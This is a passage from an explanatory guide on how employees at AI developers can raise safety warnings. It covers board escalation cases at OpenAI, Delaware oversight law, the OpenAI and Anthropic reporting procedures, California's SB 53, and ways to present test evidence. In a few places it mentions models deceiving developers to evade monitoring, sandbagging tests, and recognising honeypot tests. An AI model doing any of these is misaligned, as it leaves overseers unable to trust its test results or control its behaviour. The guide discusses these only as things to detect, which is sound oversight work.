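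A little checking could have helped a lot in the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, but Murati testified that she had sent the model she was asked about through the board. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. His earlier belief that he knew rested on second-hand information. A misleading statement about legal clearance would be serious even if the review took place, but it is a different accusation from releasing an unreviewed model.

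The directors could have investigated further before acting. The memo suggested that they talk to certain people, but Sutskever did not know whether they had. He called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He had also not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but the great majority demanded Altman's return. Within a week, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and several directors agreed to step down. Sutskever supported the reinstatement.

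Choosing so few recipients also made their motives an issue. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about Toner's possible links to Anthropic and about merger talks with the company after Altman's dismissal. He testified that, of the directors, she had seemed the most supportive of a merger. A director can be independent of management and still hold views that opponents will use to discredit a decision.

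In November 2023, the main power of OpenAI's board was to dismiss the chief executive. The following month, according to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI published a document that said the board could reverse a release decision, so directors concerned about one model now have a less drastic option.

### Aschenbrenner and the chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo describing the company's security as far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He said he first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to a couple of directors after a serious security incident a few weeks later.

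He said he heard that the directors then pressed the executives about security, as he had wanted. He also said that human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the information was a document on safety and security planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company had told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

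Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner went to the board and later lost his job, but they disagree on whether one caused the other. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that Aschenbrenner was fired for breaking the chain of command and going directly to the board. Aschenbrenner, however, says he told some of the leadership first. If he is right, following the expected order did not protect him once he went to the board.

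The case also shows why the employee should distinguish between telling people inside the company and telling people outside it. An employee who shares a security memo with a director is informing someone whose job is to oversee the company. Sharing a planning document with outside researchers may break a confidentiality rule, even if its author thinks it harmless, and it gives the company a separate reason to dismiss the employee that outsiders will find hard to assess.

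### The Q* letter

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. Some at the company thought a project called Q* might be a step towards artificial general intelligence. According to one of Reuters' sources, Q* could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, and researchers took this as a promising sign of what it might do later.

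The Verge then reported that a person familiar with the matter denied that the board had received such a letter. Reuters said that OpenAI had told staff in an internal message that both the project and a letter existed, so part of the dispute may be about which letter each source meant. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI, later found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Q* was therefore probably not the main reason for the dismissal, but the letter might still have existed.

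If the researchers did write to the board, they chose the only body above the chief executive. The directors would have needed help to judge whether success at school mathematics was dangerous, and the public accounts do not show that anyone offered any. The uncertainty about whether the board received the warning was just as damaging, because a director who can credibly deny receiving a warning is under no pressure to explain what they did about it. An employee who writes to a board should get at least one named director to confirm receipt, and keep a record of the confirmation in a way company rules allow.

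### How notice changes a director's legal position

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main operating companies are Delaware corporations. Delaware's law on directors' duty of oversight is named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision, and the state's Supreme Court set out its two branches in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up any system for bringing serious problems to the board, or if they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings ("red flags" in legal usage).

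Under either branch, shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross carelessness is not enough. A Delaware company may protect its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading modern example of a missing reporting system. A 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria in earlier years, but the shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule that managers must report such findings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk that is "mission critical", and food safety plainly was one for a company that made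 only ice cream.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular process for hearing about it. They also argued that the first crash was a red flag, and that the directors accepted management's assurances instead of investigating properly. The court let the claims against the directors proceed on both branches. Both decisions held only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue, and neither was a finding of liability after a trial.

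In a January 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight. The case involved allegations that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the area he runs, and must report red flags upwards. The chief executive's responsibility covers the whole company. An officer may also have to speak up about a sufficiently serious danger in someone else's area.

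If the engineer from the substation example finds that her board has no way to hear about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, its directors start to resemble those at Blue Bell. If the directors have a reporting system but knowingly do nothing after she sends them a clear warning, they are more like Boeing's. Under the McDonald's ruling, a safety officer who receives the same warning has a duty to report it upward as a red flag. These are analogies, and no Delaware court has decided such a case about an AI model.

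The analogies are difficult to apply because Delaware courts are much less willing to hold directors liable for taking a bad business risk than for ignoring law-breaking, and possessing a dangerous model is not in itself illegal. But SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a warning that the company has broken its framework may point to a breach of law. Such a warning is more useful to a director than a general statement that the model is frightening.

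Caremark claims also seldom succeed. The judge who wrote the original decision called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law to win on. Courts dismiss most such cases early, and many of the rest settle. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A private AI company has fewer shareholders who might sue, and some of them would lose money if the company slowed down. Shareholders would also need evidence, and since 2025 Delaware has largely limited what they can inspect to formal records, such as minutes and papers for board meetings. Sending a warning to a few directors in a disappearing email could protect it from leaks, but could also leave shareholders with no record of it.

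A stronger objection is that liability may make leaders prefer ignorance. Directors cannot consciously ignore a red flag they have never seen. The duty to have a reporting system is supposed to prevent this, but a modest system can satisfy that duty even if very little bad news reaches the board. Executives may also send sensitive findings to lawyers first, partly to keep the details confidential. The law can therefore encourage a board to set up a reporting channel while giving its members reasons not to ask what has been reported.

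Still, directors who have already received a warning are better off responding. About five weeks after the McDonald's ruling on officers, the same judge dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the harassment. An adviser would probably tell such a director to ask for an investigation and have the minutes record it, which protects the director and also gets someone to examine the model. But courts ask whether directors tried in good faith, so even a weak investigation may protect them without making anyone else safer.

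David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, held OpenAI's directors to a higher standard. He said that if Altman had released a model without a required safety review and falsely said that none was necessary, the board could not tolerate that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. Schizer was describing good practice at nonprofits and assuming the facts Musk's side hoped to prove. A board could fall well short of this standard without any director being liable under *Caremark*.

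### One recipient or several

Writing to several directors makes it more likely that one of them acts, but also that the person hiding the work finds out. Suppose each director has a 50 per cent chance of pursuing a warning and a 10 per cent chance of accidentally alerting that person. With three directors, the chance that at least one pursues the warning rises to 87.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one alerts the person rises to 27 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that directors act independently. Real directors talk to each other, so the gain from adding a third may be smaller.

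If the employee tells several people, they may also leave the matter to one another. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Directors reading a memo are in a very different position from those students, but the employee can easily guard against the same problem by asking one named director to take charge and telling the others that she has done so.

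Telling one person makes sense when the employee does not yet know who is involved, provided that person can inspect records and bring in others. If that person does nothing by an agreed date, she should tell more people. Telling several people at once is better when the danger is immediate or when any single recipient could suppress the warning. A message sent openly to a safety officer and a director also stops either from later claiming that the other did not know. Sutskever's three recipients were few enough to keep the secret, and their votes and his were enough to act. But his approach lacked someone whose job was to test the evidence before the vote.

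### One step at a time or straight to the top

Most findings should go up the management chain one step at a time. A manager or safety officer may know of a broken test or a safeguard that the employee has not seen, and a director will find the warning more convincing if it has already held up under their questions. Following this order also makes it harder for the company to dismiss her for ignoring its normal process. But each step takes time and gives another person a chance to soften the warning, so she should decide beforehand how long to wait for an answer.

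The person reporting should skip the next person up if they are involved in the concealment, or if the harm could happen before they are likely to reply. She can skip one person without going to the whole board. If a research manager is hiding a model, the safety officer may confirm the result in a day, whereas a director might first need a week to find an expert. If the safety officer and the chief executive are both involved, the next person to tell is a director.

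An employee who goes to senior leadership can lose access to the evidence, whichever route she takes. Labenz was worried about GPT-4's safety measures, so he consulted friends in AI safety and then went to the board. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI dropped him from the testing programme for this. After that, he could not run more tests to answer directors' questions. An employee who expects a similar reaction should finish the decisive tests first, if it is safe to wait, and tell the recipient where the company keeps the original logs, so that someone else can check them if she loses access.

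## How internal reports travel to executives and the board

An employee who would rather not approach a director herself can make an official report, and other people then decide who hears about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published procedures for handling such reports, and California law has required the largest developers to have such procedures since January 2026.

Suppose the engineer from the substation example has moved to another project. She gives an unreleased model the tasks that her company uses to judge whether AI could replace its researchers, and the model completes nearly all of them alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and her result suggests that the model has crossed one. A month later she learns that the result was missing from the review sent to leadership. She can't tell whether somebody removed it or forgot to include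 it.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It has one track for misconduct and another for AI safety concerns.

Misconduct includes breaking a law on the safe development, testing or use of AI, or intentionally breaking OpenAI's own policies on the subject. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that one of OpenAI's models or products could harm people. OpenAI's examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and emerging risks from new capabilities. The engineer's report fits both descriptions if somebody removed her result on purpose, but it looks more like a safety concern alone if they forgot to include it.

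When OpenAI treats a report as an allegation of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Someone checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator then takes the findings to the appropriate manager, and they agree on the outcome and any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days of making it. If the allegation is serious enough, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

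When a report raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team reviews it with subject-matter experts. They ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If they think so, they can leave the decision where it is. Otherwise, they can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The process sets no target for acknowledging the concern and no date for an update, but Compliance will tell the engineer when the review has finished.

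A separate track makes sense because people can honestly disagree about what a test result means, and an investigator who normally handles fraud or harassment cannot settle the disagreement by interviewing them. OpenAI also says most safety concerns are best discussed during ordinary work, because evaluating them takes a lot of context.

But the engineer's report is about a missing result, and the choice of track depends on whether somebody left it out on purpose. She cannot know that without an investigation. If she writes that she does not know, Compliance could reasonably treat her report as a safety concern, and then nobody is assigned to find out.

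She may be able to avoid this by mentioning the law. OpenAI's definition of misconduct requires intent for violations of company policy but not for violations of law. Since SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding, an omission that broke the framework may count as misconduct even if it was accidental. OpenAI's policy doesn't prevent the company from using both tracks for one report, so she could ask Compliance to find out who removed the result while the experts decide what it means.

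The safety track works best when a manager has kept a result from the Safety Advisory Group. The group then made its recommendation without enough information, so Compliance has an obvious reason to go back to it. The track works less well if the chief executive saw the result, accepted the risk and kept it from the board. In that case the right person decided with full information, so Compliance could close the matter without any director hearing of it, unless it also asks what the board's committee knew.

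Much also depends on which experts Compliance consults. If only a few people have worked with a model, those experts may include people who wrote the review that left the result out. OpenAI mentions a check for conflicts of interest when it describes misconduct reports, but not when it describes safety concerns.

The engineer can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Compliance manages the line and can exchange messages with her through it, and the company says it has no access to data that would identify her. But if only four people ran the test, anyone who reads her report will be able to tell from its content that one of them wrote it.

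She also needs to be careful how she gathers proof. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improperly accessing its systems, taking internal information out of the company, and using unapproved communication channels. An employee who copied Sutskever's use of disappearing email might be investigated herself.

The current policy improves on the one OpenAI published in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the older text for lacking specific protections and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leadership detailed criticism of the old policy, so it was partly judging the response to its own suggestions. OpenAI still does not say in the policy whom the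 Compliance team answers to.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic's published procedure covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company released the procedure in December 2025, AIWI noted that Anthropic handled other violations under separate policies that were not yet public. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and employees could submit them anonymously through a service run by NAVEX. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

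Anthropic updated its internal reporting procedure in February 2026. Employees can report by e-mail or through the anonymous hotline. The Responsible Scaling Officer is still the default recipient, but employees can name another leader instead. They can also raise questions informally, but these do not count as reports.

Anthropic's commitments to investigate, keep a record and inform the board apply to reports. If the engineer messages the officer to ask why her result is missing, she may believe she has reported the omission, but her question might not count as a report. She should therefore state in writing that she is making one.

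Under the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to investigate reports promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates them, and document the reports and its findings. Staff must be able to choose who receives their report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any report it determines is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and its change log lists no change to these rules.

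To get an investigation, the engineer needs to show that leaving out the result may have broken the Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether she can show this depends on the kind of capability she found. She does not have to suggest, as she would at OpenAI, that anyone acted deliberately.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if the company has determined that its risks from sabotage or automated research could significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Her result is about automated research, so leaving it out of a Risk Report could well be a breach. If the same model had instead shown that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the omission might break no rule. Anthropic has a threshold for that capability, but it doesn't have to include an internal model in a Risk Report for that reason alone. The substation attack would be even harder to report this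 way, because the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. An employee could therefore have an extremely serious finding that falls outside the only reporting procedure Anthropic has published.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the default recipient, may also have a conflict of interest, because the officer could have to investigate an omission from a Risk Report he or she approved. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. That rule might not apply if the engineer reports only that a result is missing, but it probably would if the engineer adds that the officer approved the Risk Report without it. The engineer can avoid the question by naming a different recipient from the start.

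The rule on board members is stricter than the December 2025 arrangement, but possibly not by much. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so the company could satisfy the new rule by sending the report to the same person as before. No equivalent rule covers reports about the chief executive. If the engineer believes the chief executive hid the result, the policy does not guarantee that any outside director will hear of her report before the next quarterly update, unless investigators substantiate it sooner.

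Those quarterly updates go to the board, not the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Anthropic regularly briefs the Trust on its Risk Reports. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could discover that the board never received an update, but would not judge whether the engineer was right about the model.

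### What California law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

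The process is for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Covered employees can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also use it to report that the company has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

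The company must then update her every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share them with that person.

It is unclear how many employees can use the process. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a broad reading, under which anyone responsible for information security might qualify, and a narrow one, which covers only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The engineer has a good case for qualifying because she tests for dangerous capabilities, but a colleague who came across the same result while fixing a server might not. An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower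 protections. OpenAI lets contractors use its Integrity Line, but SB 53 gives them no right to it.

The engineer would probably have to rely on the missing result more than on the capability itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Automating research is not on this list, though it might speed up the arrival of models that could do all three. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*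 criticises this exclusion because such activity could still carry catastrophic risks.

SB 53 may make the omission easier to report. It requires a large developer to follow a framework that covers how it reviews a model before extensive internal use. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the review left out a result that the framework required, the engineer can report a possible violation of the law without having to show that the model could kill anyone.

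Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it handles legal requirements, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. Violating the policy is therefore not automatically a breach of California law. The engineer would have to compare the omission with both the policy and the SB 53 framework, and she might need to make two reports.

OpenAI's safety track also does not fully match SB 53. In the main text of its policy, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when its review has finished, but does not mention monthly updates or quarterly sharing with directors. A covered employee whose report meets the law's conditions is entitled to the monthly updates whichever track OpenAI chooses. Citing SB 53 in the report would help Compliance know that those duties apply.

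The exception for accused officers gives employees limited protection. It allows the company to withhold the report from an accused officer but does not require it to, and it applies only if the employee has alleged wrongdoing by that officer. Suppose the head of research is an officer and removed the engineer's result. If she reports the omission without naming anyone, the company has to share her report with him within the quarter. If she names him and is wrong, she has accused an innocent executive in front of the directors. She could list the officers who received the result and say she does not know whether any of them acted improperly, but that might not count as an allegation.

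The engineer also cannot rely on the statutory quarterly schedule to get her finding to the board before a release. If directors receive reports every 13 weeks, and hers arrives at a random point in between, there is a 54 per cent chance (7 in 13) that it will wait more than six weeks, which is how long Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement. The law allows more frequent sharing, and a company that takes a report seriously would share it sooner.

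SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the process, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, and identifying one would be easier if only covered employees could use the channel.

An employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who makes a sincere report on thin evidence could therefore use the process properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation of whistleblower protections, which is trivial for a company of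 this size, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost it much more.

The law requires every frontier developer to give covered employees clear notice of their rights, for instance by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them one every year and having them acknowledge it. This could help the many insiders in AIWI's survey who were unaware of their company's policy, one of whom said it felt uncomfortable to ask. AIWI's *AI Companies* also cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Employees who all receive the same notice don't have to draw attention to themselves by asking for it.

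The table compares the company procedures with the legal minimum, which applies in addition to them.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance and subject-matter experts | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, or another leader | The company decides |
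| Formal investigation | Yes, for a credible allegation | No | Yes | Expected, but not defined |
| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, with exceptions | No dates | "Promptly" | Monthly updates to the employee |
| When directors hear | If OpenAI tells the Audit Committee | If Compliance takes it to the Safety and Security Committee | Every quarter, or promptly if substantiated and material | At least every quarter |
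| If a leader is accused | Conflict check before assignment | Not specified | A director must receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | No duty to share the report with the accused officer or director |

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer using public information. Such identification depends on what companies disclose about the computing power they use. Anthropic's references to its SB 53 compliance documents suggest that it also expects to be covered by the law.

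### What other companies publish

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and organisations have signed its call, including, according to AIWI, Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project. The campaign asks companies to publish the policy itself, which AIWI calls Level 1 transparency, and then to provide evidence of how well the system works (Level 2). That evidence could include the number of reports, their outcomes, and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

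OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. When Anthropic followed in December 2025, AIWI said that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

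Companies have some reason to worry about confidentiality. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. AIWI replies that companies' whistleblowing policies, in particular, describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. This seems right, because a competitor learns nothing about a model from knowing who reads complaints about it. Companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish their policies. Publishing the outcomes of reports is riskier. If a company announced that it had substantiated one report about biological weapons last quarter, an attacker might learn where to look, or the reporter's colleagues might work out who she was. Annual totals would carry much less risk.

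In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, scored eight developers' whistleblowing policies out of 10 in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. Google received 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Of the three Chinese companies, Alibaba received 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai received 0. The analysis predates the current policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the small differences between the top three no longer mean much.

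The marks for individual criteria are more informative. Google received full marks for the range of people its policy protects and for explaining how to report externally, but only 2 for how easily those people could find the policy. A Google employee may therefore have good formal protection without knowing it. Meta received 8 for accessibility, although AIWI judged that its policy was not public. This is probably because the Future of Life Institute asked whether the people covered could easily get the policy, while AIWI asked whether outsiders could evaluate the whole system. Meta's marks for substance were low, including 2 for the range of people protected.

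Google ranked first among AI developers, but AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked it among the bottom three. Although the criteria may have differed, the two results together suggest that the standard among AI companies was low.

AIWI's table and the Future of Life Institute's marks both leave out Microsoft. But the trial of GPT-4 in India began at Microsoft, so an employee there may also need a way to report that a model's review was skipped.

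Some companies described their channels as quite independent in survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). One answer was that the whistleblowing team could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Those powers would help the engineer a great deal, because the team could ask someone unconnected with the review to repeat her test. But the companies were describing themselves, and OpenAI does not mention either power in its published policy.

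None of the six companies in AIWI's table publishes regular results. Anthropic has come closest. During a review with METR, it informally gave some information about the use of its channel. It has also committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting procedure through internal and external reviews, but not to publishing the findings.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. This will show how often insiders go to the state, but not what happens inside companies. A developer that resolves every internal report and one whose staff are too frightened to report anything could both have no reports to the state.

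### Evidence on whether reporting systems work

Researchers have studied these systems on a much larger scale outside AI. In 2020, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

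Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports paid less in fines. This is surprising, because a company with more wrongdoing should have more for employees to report and more for regulators and courts to punish. The simplest explanation is that managers learned about problems while they could still fix them. If so, an executive should not take a lack of hotline reports as proof that there are no problems, or treat a rise in reports as bad news.

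Good management could explain both the reports and the low fines. Employees report more when they trust their managers, and trustworthy managers may also break the law less often. If so, adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. The study compared companies that used their reporting systems a lot with companies that used them less, so it cannot show what happens when a company without a system sets one up.

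Fines and lawsuits are also a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. Regulators can fine a company for illegal conduct that they recognise, but there may be no known way to recognise a dangerous capability, and having it may be legal. At an ordinary company, such as a retailer, a hotline that catches nine expense frauds out of ten has done well. An AI company might receive only one report about a concealed capability in several years, and a channel that lost that report would have failed even if it handled every other complaint perfectly.

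AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said that their whistleblowing channels had uncovered over 80 per cent of the loss. This is weaker evidence than Stubben and Welch's because EQS has a commercial interest in the answer and companies can count only the losses they discovered. Leaving out undiscovered losses makes the channels look more effective than they were.

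A developer could get more relevant evidence by testing its own channel. It could ask a trusted employee to report an invented result through the hotline, then measure how long the report took to reach the board's safety committee and how much of its content remained. A director would have to arrange the test without telling the people who run the channel, and stop it before anyone halted real work. One test would show whether an honest report about a missing result could reach the board, but it would provide little evidence of how the company would treat a report that accused its chief executive.

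## Presenting the evidence

A warning can reach the right person in time and still leave them unsure what to do about it. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, spoke to NASA by telephone about the cold weather. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought they were recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it was his decision not to take the matter higher.

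A warning to someone who has to decide about an AI model should cover what the model did and under what conditions, how sure the reporter is, which threshold or legal duty the result relates to, what decision the reporter wants, and by when.

The conditions include the model's version, the tools it had, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it made and whether anyone helped it. Delaney and colleagues say much of the evidence on internal models is most informative when it compares them with publicly available ones. If a public model can do the same thing, stopping the internal one will achieve much less.

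The exact wording of a claim about a threshold matters. The engineer in the earlier example found that a model could complete nearly all of a set of research tasks alone. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Her result is evidence for the first condition but does not establish it, because she has not measured the cost and real research includes work that her tasks leave out. If she writes that the model "has crossed the threshold", anyone who knows the policy can correct her, and the chief executive may remember only the correction.

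A deadline needs a reason, so that the reader knows what will happen if nobody decides in time. "Please decide by Friday morning, because the team connects the model to the internet that afternoon" is harder to put off than "Please reply by Friday."

### Capability, tendency and concealment

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to argue separately about a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. An employee raising a warning similarly needs to separate what a model can do, what it tends to do and what people have hidden about it, because each requires different proof.

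One genuine success is enough to prove a capability. The reporter needs the complete log and, ideally, a colleague who has reproduced the result on a clean machine. She also has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a hint from a person, an answer left in a folder the model could read, or a scoring error. Proving a capability is absent is much harder, partly because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

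A model that can write an attack when asked may never do so on its own. Evidence of a tendency to misbehave has to come from many situations in which the model could do so without being told to, including "honeypot" tests, in which it appears to be unwatched. The reporter should also count the occasions on which the model behaved well. Logs from real use are valuable because a model may recognise a honeypot as a test.

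To prove that a person concealed a result, an engineer needs documents as well as test results. She needs the original result, the later draft without it, and a record of who had each version and when. Even then, an editor may have cut the result because he thought it was wrong. She can defend saying "The result is in Monday's draft and missing from Thursday's, and five people could edit the file," but probably not "The head of research buried it," unless she has a message in which he says so.

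The person escalating the concern should keep the accusation of concealment separate from the finding about what the model can do. If both are in the same paragraph and the accusation turns out to be unfair, a reader has an excuse to ignore the finding as well.

### What a few test runs can show

Suppose a model succeeds in three runs out of ten. (The figures here and in the next part are illustrative.) If the successes are genuine, the model has the capability, even if it fails in later runs. But its success rate is still very uncertain. The standard 95 per cent interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

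Even the bottom of that range could be serious. An attacker who can try 50 times, with a 7 per cent chance each time, has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

Ten failures in ten attempts are only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail all ten attempts in about one such test in 20, so the result does not rule out a rate that high at the usual level of confidence (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 300 straight failures. One success in ten, which the manager in the substation example dismissed as an artefact, is compatible with a rate as high as 45 per cent.

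All this assumes that the test counts successes correctly. Many tests only flag a possible capability, and the flag may be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 models have the dangerous capability, the chance that any one of them has it before testing (the "prior") is 5 per cent. Suppose the test detects 80 per cent of the real cases, or 40 models, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950, or 95 models. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 have the capability, so one positive result raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent.

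If the flagged models then take a second, independent test that is equally accurate, it would flag 32 of the 40 real cases and about 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The probability that a model flagged by both tests is a real case is therefore 32 out of 41.5, or about 77 per cent.

The second figure holds only if the two results are independent. Repeating a test will usually clear a false alarm caused by chance, but the same false alarm will recur if it came from an answer file that the model could read. If permanent faults of this kind caused half the false alarms, about 50 of the 95 would recur, and the second figure would fall from 77 to 39 per cent. A colleague who reruns the engineer's files can catch a mistake in how she ran them, but catching a flaw in the test takes a different test, preferably one that somebody else designed.

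People can also honestly draw different conclusions from the same result because they started with different estimates of how likely a problem was. After one positive test, an executive who thought the chance was 1 per cent should move to about 7 per cent, and an engineer who started at 20 per cent should move to 67. Reporting the test's accuracy separately from one's own overall belief therefore helps the reader apply the result to her own starting point. If someone else has run a working attack against a fresh copy of the software, the reader no longer has to rely on a positive test result.

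### How much proof is enough

Delaying can be the right decision even if the capability probably isn't real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *C* the expected loss from a delay, and *L* the expected loss if the capability is real and the company carries on. The expected loss from carrying on is *p* × *L*, so the company should delay when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*.

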